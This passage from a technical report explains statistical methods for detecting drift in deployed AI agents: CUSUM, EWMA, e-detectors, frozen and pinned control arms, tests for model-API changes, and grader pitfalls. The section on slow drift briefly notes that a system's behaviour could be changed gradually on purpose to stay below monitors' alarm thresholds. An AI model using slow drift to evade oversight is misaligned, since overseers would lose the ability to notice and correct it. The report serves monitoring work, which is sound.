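where X is the day's score and λ is the weight of the newest day. With λ = 0.2, yesterday's score has 80% of the weight of today's, the day before has 64%, and so on. This averaging reduces the standard deviation from 5.7 points to 1.9. If the operator sets the limit at three standard deviations, the alarm comes when Z falls below 74.3%. After the fall to 70%, the expected value of Z is 78.0% on the first day, 76.4% on the second, 75.1% on the third and 74.1% on the fourth, so a typical delay is about four days.

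EWMA charts work directly with daily scores. If the operator estimates the spread from past daily scores, the estimate includes ordinary day effects, which the pass/fail CUSUM leaves out. The time to a false alarm is still an approximation that depends on daily scores being independent and roughly normal.

Offline segmentation looks at a finished log and divides it into stretches with different behaviour. PELT, a widely used algorithm, chooses the dates that minimise

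(misfit within the segments) + β × (number of changes)

The penalty β stops PELT from treating every bad day as a new segment. For example, if the booking agent passes 80% of runs for 30 days and 70% for the next 30, splitting the log in the middle reduces the misfit (twice the negative log-likelihood) by about 40. A typical penalty is around 12, so PELT reports a change. It finds the exact minimum without trying every combination of dates because it discards dates that can no longer be part of the best solution.

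E-divisive needs no model of the data and can handle several series at once, such as the fingerprints of traces. It looks for a date where observations on opposite sides differ much more than observations on the same side, then shuffles the observations to see how often chance produces a gap that large. The shuffling assumes that observations are independent.

These methods suit an operator looking back in September to find which week of the summer the scores changed. If the operator reruns them every morning and acts on any new change they detect, the problem of repeated testing returns.

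#### Guarantees without independent runs

An anytime-valid method keeps its guarantee however often the operator looks at the results. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed such methods for data that may be neither independent nor identically distributed. An e-detector is a measure of evidence M that satisfies

E[M at time N] ≤ E[N]

for any rule that decides when to stop (N), as long as nothing has changed. Suppose the operator stops and raises an alarm when M reaches 1,000. M is then at least 1,000, so by the inequality the average time to a false alarm must also be at least 1,000 observations.

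CUSUM is an e-detector if the operator multiplies the evidence from each run instead of adding its logarithm. A pass multiplies the running value M by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, and a failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. If M has fallen below 1, the operator resets it to 1 before the next run. At a pass rate of 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, and at any higher rate it is below 1. The guarantee therefore requires only that the chance of passing never falls below 80% before the change, whatever happened in earlier runs, so the runs can be correlated.

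A slow day with a pass rate of 75% violates this condition. The operator can set a lower floor, but this makes detection slower. If ordinary conditions never push the rate below 77%, a CUSUM that compares 77% with 70% takes about 530 runs instead of 245 to detect the change at the same guaranteed false-alarm rate.

Shin and colleagues recommend a related method, Shiryaev–Roberts, when ordinary conditions vary over time. It adds 1 to M before each multiplication, so M grows faster and reaches the same threshold no later than CUSUM does, with the same guarantee. They also describe a stricter version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it takes longer to detect a change that comes later. An operator who doesn't know how large the fall will be can average several e-detectors designed for falls of different sizes. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review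 of the field, explains that this average is still an e-detector and so keeps the guarantee.

Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method on the points difference in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They set it to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned. The example shows that the method works on messy data, though basketball scores may behave differently from agent logs.

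| Method | What it assumes | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Independent runs and known pass rates before and after | The shortest worst-case delay for a given time to a false alarm |
| EWMA | Independent, roughly normal daily scores with a stable spread | An approximate time to a false alarm |
| PELT | A statistical model of each segment and a chosen penalty | The best-fitting dates, but no false-alarm rate |
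| E-divisive | Independent observations | Dates and p-values without a model of the data |
| E-detectors | A limit on how bad ordinary conditions can be | A minimum average time to a false alarm, even for correlated runs |

For the booking suite, a CUSUM on individual runs and an EWMA on daily scores are sensible starting points, since both take a few lines of code. Segmentation can then help date a change after an alarm.

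### What goes wrong on live logs

#### A changing mix of tasks

The booking suite has the same 50 tasks every day, but customers' requests vary. Suppose the agent passes 90% of simple trips and 50% of complex ones. If three-quarters of requests are simple, the overall pass rate is 80%. If that share drops to half in the holiday season, the pass rate falls to 70%, and an ordinary CUSUM would raise an alarm within days, although neither the agent nor the service has changed.

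One remedy is stratification, in which the operator keeps separate pass rates for simple and complex trips, then combines them with fixed weights of 75% and 25%. In the holiday season, the combined rate stays at 80%.

A risk-adjusted CUSUM goes further and gives every task its own scores. Statisticians use it to monitor surgeons, whose patients differ in risk. Let a be the task's normal pass rate and R the factor by which the change multiplies the odds of passing (the ratio of passes to failures). For a fall from 80% to 70%, the odds go from 4 to 2.33, so R = 0.583. The scores are

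pass: ln[R/(1 − a + Ra)]

failure: ln[1/(1 − a + Ra)]

| Task's normal pass rate | Score for a pass | Score for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.04 | +0.50 |
| 50% | −0.31 | +0.23 |
| 20% | −0.45 | +0.09 |

A failure on a reliable task counts almost six times as much as a failure on a task that the agent usually fails. This weighting also shortens the delay on a fixed suite. If the success rate on the 40 easy tasks falls from 95% to 82.5% and the rate on the ten hard ones stays at 20%, the delay with the threshold of ln 1000 is about 160 runs instead of 245. The adjustment depends on good estimates of a, so on live traffic the operator has to group similar requests and estimate a rate for each group.

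#### Correlated runs and day effects

CUSUM treats each failure as separate evidence. If the flight-search service goes down for ten minutes and 18 runs in a row fail, the total rises by 7.3, enough to trigger an alarm on its own. The operator can reduce the risk of such false alarms by recording outages separately and rerunning the affected tasks, or by capping how much a single day can add to the total.

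Day effects cause the same problem in a milder form. If they have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average time to a false alarm with h = ln 1000 falls from more than two years to less than one, by a rough calculation. The operator can correct for this by raising the threshold.

#### Slow drift and moving baselines

It is not always obvious whether the baseline should be fixed or rolling. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two in a simulation. Five agents built on GPT-4o-mini asked each other 50 questions, and the correct answers to ten of them changed over time. Limits based on an early period repeatedly produced false alarms as the agents learned the new answers. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 rounds mostly avoided them.

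However, a lasting change soon becomes part of a rolling baseline. Helm and colleagues prove that once the whole window lies after the change, the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. If the booking operator compares each day with the previous 14, they have two weeks to notice the fall before the baseline has also dropped to 70%. Using CUSUM with the rolling baseline does not solve this.

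Slow drift may never set off an alarm. If the agent loses half a point a week, it is ten points worse after 20 weeks, but on any day it is only about one point below its average for the previous four weeks. Someone could also change a system's behaviour this slowly on purpose to avoid being noticed.

The proof assumes independent, identically distributed observations, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge do not occur in practice or in their own simulation. They also conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate changes and catch every harmful one. For a fixed suite whose correct answers stay the same, a fixed baseline is clearly better, and the operator should change that baseline only after investigating why the scores moved. On live traffic, the operator can use a rolling baseline to catch sudden changes and compare each month with a fixed reference period to catch slow ones.

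#### A baseline from too little data

The calculations above assume the operator knows the pass rate was 80%. Four days of runs give a standard error of 2.8 points if all tasks are equally hard, so an estimate of 80% could easily come from an agent whose true rate is 77%. In that case, with h = ln 1000, the average time to a false alarm falls from more than 40,000 runs (over two years) to about 2,800 (eight weeks). A month of runs reduces the standard error to about one point.

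An error in the other direction is harder to notice. If the true rate was 83%, the CUSUM rarely raises a false alarm, but the agent has to get worse by several more points before the total starts to rise.

#### Many series at once

An operator who monitors 20 series, each with one false alarm a year, will get up to 20 false alarms a year. To bring the total back to one a year, each series needs a false-alarm rate of one in 20 years. For CUSUM, this means raising the threshold by ln 20 = 3.0, which delays detection of the ten-point fall by about 106 runs, or two days. This delay is small, but it is still a reason not to add series that nobody would act on.

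Averaging the series into one number avoids the extra alarms but can hide a change that affects only one series. Dubey therefore keeps a separate CUSUM for each type of signal and raises an alarm when the highest one exceeds a threshold taken from healthy runs.

Large monitoring systems need much stricter thresholds. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial model endpoints over more than four months, more than 500,000 in total. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would have produced more than 25,000 alarms. The researchers set the threshold at 12 standard deviations and found 37 suspected changes.

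The measuring equipment can change too. *ProbeID* (2026) reports repeated measurements of tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. After 77 days, ten tools appeared to have drifted. The researchers counted only seven, excluding two that belonged to their own test harness and one that had changed because of the computer running the measurements.

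### Calibrating and testing a detector

Formulas for thresholds depend on assumptions that live logs rarely meet, so the operator should also set the threshold from their own data. One way is block resampling, in which the operator draws whole weeks at random, with repetition, from 13 stable weeks and joins them into thousands of artificial years. They run the detector on each artificial year and adjust the threshold until it gives one false alarm a year on average. They draw whole weeks because shuffling individual results would break up bad days and runs of bad days, which would make the threshold too low.

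The artificial years contain only 13 different weeks, so the method can't show how the detector would react to a holiday rush or a type of outage that didn't happen in those weeks. If the agent was already drifting then, the drift becomes part of the baseline.

The operator should then run the detector on a different stable period. Nothing changed during that period, so every alarm is false, as in Kaplan's null test. Şenol set thresholds using only conversations without a planned change, choosing the most sensitive setting that kept false alarms within a fixed limit. Still, none of the detectors, which included CUSUM and EWMA, gave a reliable early warning across models. A single 100-turn conversation contained only enough data to detect very large drops.

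A detector that raises no alarms may be insensitive, so the operator also needs to test it on planted changes. A simple way is to take a stable log, choose a random starting date, and turn one in eight passes after it into failures, which lowers the pass rate from 80% to 70%. Repeating this from many dates shows the typical detection delay. Running the agent against a copy of the flight-search service that returns fares in a new format is a more realistic test, and it also shows which other series change. The operator should plant many changes, because a small number gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the detector finds 16 out of 20 within a week, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 58% to 92%.

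Past incidents are another source of test cases. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), which covers ordinary software rather than AI agents, describes a tool that shows engineers how a proposed check would have classified past incidents and noise. Meta built it after frequent false alarms led engineers to stop investigating. The paper also notes that a well-tuned check can become miscalibrated as the service it monitors changes.

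The same applies to agents. Dubey calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then used it on another, Llama-3.1-8B, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and was close to chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones. After recalibration on Llama-3.1-8B, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time. The booking operator should therefore recalibrate the monitor whenever they deliberately replace the model.

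### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, January 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index to detect drift in systems of several cooperating agents. The index combines 12 metrics in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group | Weight | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of reasoning, calibration of confidence |
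| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, parameter values |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, efficiency of handovers, keeping to roles |
| Behavioural limits | 0.20 | Output length, new types of error, human interventions |

The first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index covers a rolling window of 50 interactions and triggers an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

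All the evidence in Rath's paper comes from a simulation of 847 workflows, which used the supposed characteristics of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also generated the correctness labels. The reported results, such as a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems, therefore reflect the simulation's assumptions, not the behaviour of real agents. Rath presents the results as projections but also writes that the fall in success "validates" drift as a critical reliability problem, which a simulation can't do.

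Some of the results are also partly circular. Rath sorts systems into "stable" and "drifted" by their index score, then reports that drifted systems need three times as many human interventions and have almost six times as many conflicts between agents. But the index includes the rate of human intervention and the level of agreement, so a low score makes both results more likely.

The alarm rule's baseline of 20 interactions is too small. A tool that normally appears in 20% of interactions could easily appear in anywhere from one to seven of the first 20. Also, if the window moves forward one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so they provide little independent confirmation.

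The index can also miss a severe change in a single metric. In Rath's simulations, systems without countermeasures started at 0.94. If one tool metric then fell to zero and the others stayed the same, the index would drop only to about 0.86. If two fell to zero, it would still be about 0.78, above the alarm threshold. So a changed fare format that affected only the parameter values in the agent's tool calls would never trigger an alarm.

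Rath is mainly interested in agents that get worse as their interactions accumulate, so the index was not designed to detect a changed external service. The 12 metrics are reasonable things to log, but for the booking agent, separate series with tested thresholds would be more sensitive and easier to interpret than the combined index.

### Evidence from real agent logs

Change-point detectors have had very little validation on real agent logs. None of these studies ran one on a long production log with known changes and reported both the detector's false-alarm rate and detection delay.

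Amazon's system comes closest. It had handled more than 5,000 real alarms, and its log review found an actual change to decimals in an external data service. Kujanpää and colleagues describe three problems the system uncovered, but they do not report how often the review raised false alarms, how long it took to notice the change to decimals, or which changes it missed. Their results are good evidence that tool logs can reveal environment-induced drift, but an operator can't use them to choose a threshold.

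Dubey used live agents and real tools but injected most of the failures, and the monitor is designed to detect problems within a run rather than lasting change across weeks. When failures arose naturally, monitors calibrated on healthy runs ranked them no better than chance and caught only one of three fabricated results. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector for drift in an agent's persona, whose thresholds were set with 100 synthetic prompts.

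The studies that followed real services over several months tracked models or tools, not whole agents. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitored model endpoints and reported 37 suspected changes, but there was no public explanation to check them against. *ProbeID* monitored the tools that agents use. Both suggest that these components change without notice, but neither shows how often such a change affects an agent's pass rate.

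## Telling an environment change from a model or harness change

The booking operator's CUSUM raised an alarm on 5 June and dated the change to about 1 June, but it would have done the same whatever the cause. The pass rate could have fallen from 80% to 70% because the flight-search service, the model or the system prompt changed, or because the grader became stricter. If the score comes from customers' requests, customers may also have started asking for harder trips.

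### Three control arms

To separate the causes, the operator runs the same 50 tasks with the same harness and grader in three arms:

- The live arm uses the current model and the live services. This is the ordinary daily test.
- The frozen arm uses the current model with a copy of the services that returns replies recorded in, say, April.
- The pinned arm uses the live services with an open-weight model that the operator stores and runs on their own hardware, so no provider can change it.

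| What changed | Live arm | Frozen arm | Pinned arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight-search service's response format | Falls | Steady | Probably falls |
| Availability of the flights named in the tasks | Falls | Steady | Falls |
| The provider's model | Moves | Moves | Steady |
| The harness | Moves | Moves | Moves, perhaps by a different amount |
| The grader | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| The trips customers ask for | Steady | Steady | Steady |

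A new response format and a sold-out flight produce the same pattern, so the operator has to check by hand that each failing task still has a correct answer. A harness change and a grader change also look alike, but the operator can tell them apart by regrading saved trajectories from May with the current grader. If the May scores fall too, the grader has changed. When customers start asking for harder trips, only the pass rate on their requests falls, because all three arms use fixed tasks.

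Running the pinned model on the frozen services is also useful. With deterministic serving software, this combination gives identical results every day until someone edits the harness or the grader. One run of the suite is therefore enough to detect an edit that affects any of the 50 tasks, without statistical tests.

### The difference-in-differences estimate

The live arm alone shows how far the score fell. Subtracting the change in the frozen arm removes whatever the model, harness and grader contributed:

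environment effect = (live after − live before) − (frozen after − frozen before)

Suppose the live arm's pass rate falls from 80% to 70% and the frozen arm's falls from 82% to 81%. The estimate is −10 − (−1) = −9 points. The two arms don't need to start at the same pass rate. A frozen copy is often slightly easier because recorded replies never time out, but the subtraction cancels that advantage if it stays constant.

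The price is more runs, because the estimate contains the random error of four pass rates instead of two. If the live arm falls from 80% to 70% while the frozen arm stays at 80%, the variances of single runs add up to 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.69. For 80% power at the 5% level, the operator needs

7.85 × 0.69/0.01 ≈ 540 runs

in each of the four cells. A plain before-and-after comparison needs about 290 in each of two. The total rises from 580 runs to 2,160, and at 50 runs a day in each arm the operator needs 11 days on each side instead of six.

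These figures treat all tasks as equally hard. On a fixed suite with a within-task variance of 0.05, the requirement falls to 157 runs per cell, and the plain comparison needs 79. An operator who has run both arms for months already knows the "before" rates well and needs only about 290 new runs in each arm, even if the tasks are equally hard.

The subtraction can save time when day effects are large. Day effects caused by a busy model server affect the live and frozen arms alike, so they cancel if both arms run at the same hours. With 500 runs a day in each arm and day effects of this kind of 3 points, the operator could detect a five-point fall with two days of data on each side instead of seven. Day effects from a slow flight-search service remain because they affect only the live arm.

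If the estimate is close to zero and the frozen arm's performance has also fallen, the environment is probably not the main cause. But an estimate that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself rule out an environmental cause.

The operator has to set up the frozen arm before anything goes wrong. Logs of old tool replies may allow them to build a frozen copy after the alarm, but they can't run May's model on it if the provider has since replaced that model. They can still compare the live and frozen arms in June, with about 290 runs in each, but only by assuming the frozen copy is exactly as hard as the live service used to be.

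### How much live services move scores

ToolBench, a 2023 test of tool use, relied on a large collection of real online services. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated part of it months after its release with the same fixed version of GPT-3.5 and with ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools. All four methods they tried had lower pass rates than the published ones. When they scanned the services, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the service was unavailable in some way, and some because the benchmark's access key no longer gave permission.

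To test whether dead services could have lowered ToolBench scores, StableToolBench switched off 10%, 20% and then 50% of the tools that still worked, and pass rates fell substantially. The environment could therefore have contributed to the original decline in scores, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because ToolBench's grader was unreliable too.

Tests on live websites have the same problem. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, expired within a year. At that rate, the booking suite would lose six of its 50 tasks in a year. If the agent used to pass 80% of those, its score would fall by almost ten points with no change in the agent. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that the correct answer to a task can change, and that sites increasingly block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs.

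*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a later benchmark for web search, promises to repair broken tasks or replace them with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable but changes the task mix, so anyone tracking one agent over time should compare results only on the tasks that appear in both versions.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often live tools still return the same result by repeating 246 recorded sequences of tool calls on live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% reproduced the recorded result. Nearly all the rest still worked but returned something different, and only 0.4% of completed calls failed because a data format had changed or stored data had vanished. Another 320 calls failed for unidentified reasons. Tools for software developers reproduced 90% of results, while searches of scholarly and government sources reproduced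 19–25%.

Most of these differences are normal for a live service. A flight search run in April and again in June, for example, should return current fares each time. For a control arm, checking that the service is still up is therefore a poor test of whether the environment has stayed the same.

### What a frozen copy cannot answer

To build a frozen arm, the booking operator records every request to the flight-search service and its reply during a stable period. They also need a private copy of the reservation database, which they reset before each run. They have to freeze the date the agent sees too, or the agent may search for departures that nobody recorded.

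A recording contains responses only to requests that have already been made. In the benchmark by Kamiński and colleagues, a call with no close enough match in the recording returns an error, so an agent that finds a new but valid way to reach the goal fails. They accept this because the recording gives every model the same environment, and they describe their scores as lower bounds.

In a control arm, this limit can produce a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the provider replaces the model with one that books flights equally well but searches by airport code instead of city name. The live arm stays at 80%, but the frozen arm falls from 80% to 70% because many searches have no recorded reply. The difference-in-differences estimate is +10 points, as if the flight-search service had improved. The operator should log the share of calls with no recorded reply and distrust the frozen arm when that share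 rises.

If a request has no stored reply, Guo and colleagues' system calls the real service, and if that fails, GPT-4 writes a plausible reply from the service's documentation. This is a reasonable way to keep a benchmark running, but it weakens a control because live replies can enter the frozen arm and the model that invents replies can change. A better option for the booking operator is a small working imitation of the flight search, with its own fixed list of flights. It can answer any search, though it takes more work to build and may lack quirks of the real service that matter.

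### When the model and the environment interact

Difference-in-differences assumes that the effects of separate changes add up, which may not hold because one model can handle an environment change that makes another fail. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names, so they had to find out by trial what each one did. In one condition, some names moved to different tools between tasks. Each condition had 20 episodes of five tasks.

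| Model | Episodes completed, names fixed | Episodes completed, names reassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |

With 20 episodes per cell, a difference such as 100% against 90% could easily be chance, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large for that. This gap limits what the pinned arm can show. If the operator's pinned model is weaker than the current one, it may fail on a new fare format that the current model handles. If it already fails nearly every task, its pass rate can barely drop. A pinned model should pass most of the tasks before the change, and even then its decline only suggests that something in the environment has changed. The live and frozen arms are needed to measure how the change affects the current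 agent.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of planted environment changes in more detail. Agents learn by experiment which of four actions suits each case under a hidden rule. Partway through, the rule changes without notice. A new factor replaces an old one, and the effect of another factor reverses. Scores run from 0 for random choices to 100 for the best possible choices.

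Without the change, scores were 6.2 points higher on average. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points, GPT-6 Sol hardly changed, and the weakest models gained less than one point, apparently because they had learned too little for the change to hurt them. The immediate drop was much larger, averaging 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change for the six models that were clearly above chance. By the last two batches, these models were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

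The average of 6.2 points is so much smaller partly because it also includes cases from before the change and models whose scores had little room to fall. An operator who compares calendar months can understate a drop in the same way. If the flight-search format changed in the middle of June, a ten-point fall would look like five points when comparing May with June. The sizes of these drops don't carry over to real services, because Wang and colleagues designed their changes to alter which action was best, and a new fare format may be much milder.

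#### Two changes in the same week

Suppose the provider updates the model in the same week that the fare format changes. The live arm falls from 80% to 65%, and the frozen arm falls from 80% to 75%. The operator can attribute five points of the live arm's drop to the new model and the other ten to the new format. However, the ten points measure only the format's effect on the new model. The old model might have lost two points or twenty, and the operator can't test this if the provider has withdrawn it.

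The arms can't separate two changes that affect the same part of the system. If the payment page also changed that week, the live arm shows only the combined loss. The operator would then need extra arms that freeze one service at a time, such as one that combines recorded flight searches with the live payment page. Each extra arm needs several hundred runs, so it makes sense to add them only if the first comparison suggests the environment is responsible.

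### Testing the model service by itself

The frozen arm is an expensive way to check whether a provider has changed a model. Cheaper tests send the model a few very short prompts instead of running tasks.

#### Log-probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to its most likely next tokens. Some providers return these along with the text. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to each endpoint every hour, asked for one token, and compared each day's 24 replies with the previous day's. They calculated how far each token's average log probability had moved, then averaged these distances over all the tokens. Averaging is necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model is the same, partly because batch sizes on the server change.

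They suspected a change when this distance passed their threshold of 12 standard deviations from its recent average and also exceeded 1.0. A shift of 1.0 in a log probability multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7. Of the 189 endpoints, 29 met both conditions at least once, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes were in open-weight models. Two of the providers they contacted replied, and both declined to give details.

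The researchers also tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. It scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, and could detect a single step of additional training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year. Repeating 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 and was slightly less accurate, at 87.8%. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

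The survey's strict alarm rule could easily have missed the small changes that the method detected in the laboratory.

#### Tests that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for detecting model changes without log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, rounding differences on the server determine which token is chosen, so the same prompt can produce either one. Even a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and the prompt then produces the same token every time.

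B3IT finds such prompts by sending many short random inputs three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. It samples the chosen prompts 50 times for reference, and each later check takes three samples from each of five prompts. In laboratory tests, B3IT ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only text cost $67 a year and reached 88%.

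The researchers then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. In the entry for 29 January, the company reported that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

These surveys give a rough idea of how often a model change might coincide with an environment change. The log-probability survey found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so about 3% of endpoints would change in any given two weeks. B3IT's survey, which covered mostly inexpensive models, found eight changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days, or about 9% in two weeks. Rates also vary a lot between providers. For example, the log-probability survey detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

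*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a provider is serving the open-weight model it advertises. The tester sends 100 ordinary prompts to the provider once each and runs each prompt 100 times on a trusted local copy. The tester then scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the local model. If the two models are the same, the provider's answer to each prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 local answers. If the provider's answers cluster at one end of the ranking or in the middle, the models differ.

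The test reliably detected hidden instructions that a provider might add to the prompt. It was weaker at detecting quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits to save money. For two of the three models tested, it flagged the 8-bit version about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. It did better on the 4-bit versions, with average detection rates of 39% to 64% across different shares of rerouted traffic.

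This test suits an operator whose agent already uses an open-weight model through a provider. If the operator runs the same weights in the pinned arm, the live and pinned arms differ only in how the provider serves the model.

#### What a quiet monitor rules out

If a log-probability monitor detects no change through early June, the provider probably hasn't swapped the booking agent's model for a clearly different one. This check costs a few cents and removes one of the more likely alternatives to an environment change.

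The monitor can miss smaller changes and changes that don't affect the first token, such as a new setting that makes long answers end sooner. It sends one letter, while the agent sends thousands of tokens with tool definitions, and a provider may route the two kinds of request to different servers. A fault may also affect only some requests, as in Anthropic's 2025 incidents. The monitor also doesn't test the harness, the grader or the environment.

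An alarm from the monitor is also limited evidence, because these methods can detect changes far too small to affect flight bookings and can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Only the frozen arm can show whether the change made the agent worse.

### When the grader is the cause

ToolBench's grader shows how much a judge can affect a score. GPT-3.5 first judged whether each task was solvable, and tasks it labeled unsolvable usually counted as passes. Guo and colleagues ran two methods three times each on the same 200 tasks. The grader labeled 23 to 40 tasks unsolvable when the method was step-by-step reasoning, and 54 to 68 when the method explored several paths. It counted almost the same number of tasks as solved, 16 to 20 for step-by-step reasoning and 17 to 22 for the multi-path method, but their pass rates were 32–38% and 47–55%, respectively.

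They replaced this procedure with a fixed list of 765 solvable tasks, chosen by a vote of three stronger models, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. Deciding once which tasks count is a good idea for any suite that will run for months.

A grader can also depend on the environment. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a model checks each claim in an agent's answer against the current version of the web page the agent cites. *EverydayBench* regraded the same trajectories for 77 tasks 20 and 30 days later, and attributes any change in the score to the web because the answers were fixed. Five repeated gradings of one set ranged only from 85.5% to 86.3%, so random noise in the judge was small. However, an update to the judge model during those 30 days could also have changed the score. Grading against stored copies of the cited pages would rule that out.

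The booking suite's database check is safer, but it can still give wrong results. If the airline's reservation system starts storing fares without taxes, a grader that compares total prices will fail correct bookings.

#### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known argument over whether a model had got worse was partly about grading. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released a few months apart. They found that the models' behaviour had changed significantly, with better results on some tasks and worse ones on others (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, *You've Changed*, 2025). Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

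Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. In the coding test, the later GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code. The grader tried to run the reply as it stood, so it failed code that might have been correct. In another test, the model had to say whether numbers were prime, and all the numbers were. The earlier version tended to answer "prime" and the later one "not prime", whatever the number, so the score collapsed even though neither version was working out the answer.

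Their objection is a convincing criticism of the claim that GPT-4 had become less able, but the change was still not harmless, because a program that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working. The distinction matters to an operator mainly when choosing a repair. If the agent only formats its answers differently, a line in the prompt or a more tolerant parser may fix it, whereas a real loss of ability may require a different model.

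### Change records and tool replies

The operator should also use evidence that doesn't depend on pass rates. The simplest is a dated record of every change to the prompt, tool definitions, retry rules, model name and grader. If nobody can change the harness without leaving an entry, and the record shows no edits between 25 May and 5 June, the harness probably didn't cause the drift.

Changelogs from outside companies help too, but their dates can match the fall by coincidence. Suppose the services that the booking agent uses publish a total of 20 changes a year, and the CUSUM can date the fall only to within a week. The chance that at least one unrelated change falls in that week is about 32%. An entry is more convincing if it also predicts which tasks should fail. For example, if a service starts listing base fare and taxes separately, tasks that ask for the cheapest flight should fail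 more often, but tasks that name a particular flight should not.

Saved tool replies can show whether the format changed and on which day. Given the measurements by Kamiński and colleagues, an automatic check should compare the names and types of the fields and ignore ordinary differences in their contents, or it will raise alarms constantly. It should also track the typical range of each number to catch cases like the one at Amazon, where a service switched from percentages to decimals.

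An agent's own account is poor evidence of whether its environment changed. Wang and colleagues asked their agents to describe the hidden rule before and after it changed, and the two descriptions were identical in 36% of the episodes they could compare.

Companies often introduce a new format gradually, so for a few days some requests get the old format and others get the new one. The operator can then compare old-format and new-format runs from the same day, with the same model, harness and grader. As long as the new format is assigned at random, this comparison isolates its effect better than any comparison of May with June.

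If the rollout is complete, the operator can reverse the change for the agent alone. A few lines of code can add the base fare and taxes and return the single number that the service used to provide. The operator then runs the tasks about 290 times with this adapter and 290 times without it, on the same days. If the agent passes 80% of runs with the adapter and 70% without it, the new format is the cause, and the operator can keep the adapter as the fix.

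## What the Claude Code incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that lets a Claude model read a user's files, edit them and run commands. Between August 2025 and April 2026, users complained several times that it had got worse. Anthropic later gave causes and dates for some of these declines, and an outside company tested the agent daily for part of the period. Researchers can therefore test detection methods on a real agent with known faults.

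The causes Anthropic confirmed were all in its servers or the harness, not in external tools or websites. The incidents are therefore more useful for studying how to detect a change than how to trace one to the environment.

### Three server faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and early September. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Users whose requests went to the wrong server usually had their later requests sent there too, so some people had far worse service than others.

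On 25 August, engineers deployed a wrong setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI processors. Models then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. According to an early notice quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, a fault in Opus 4.1 around that date lasted 56.5 hours. A daily test would have run two or three times during that period.

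In the same week, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug. The servers used a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens, and at certain batch sizes the search returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which looks like run-to-run variance to a user.

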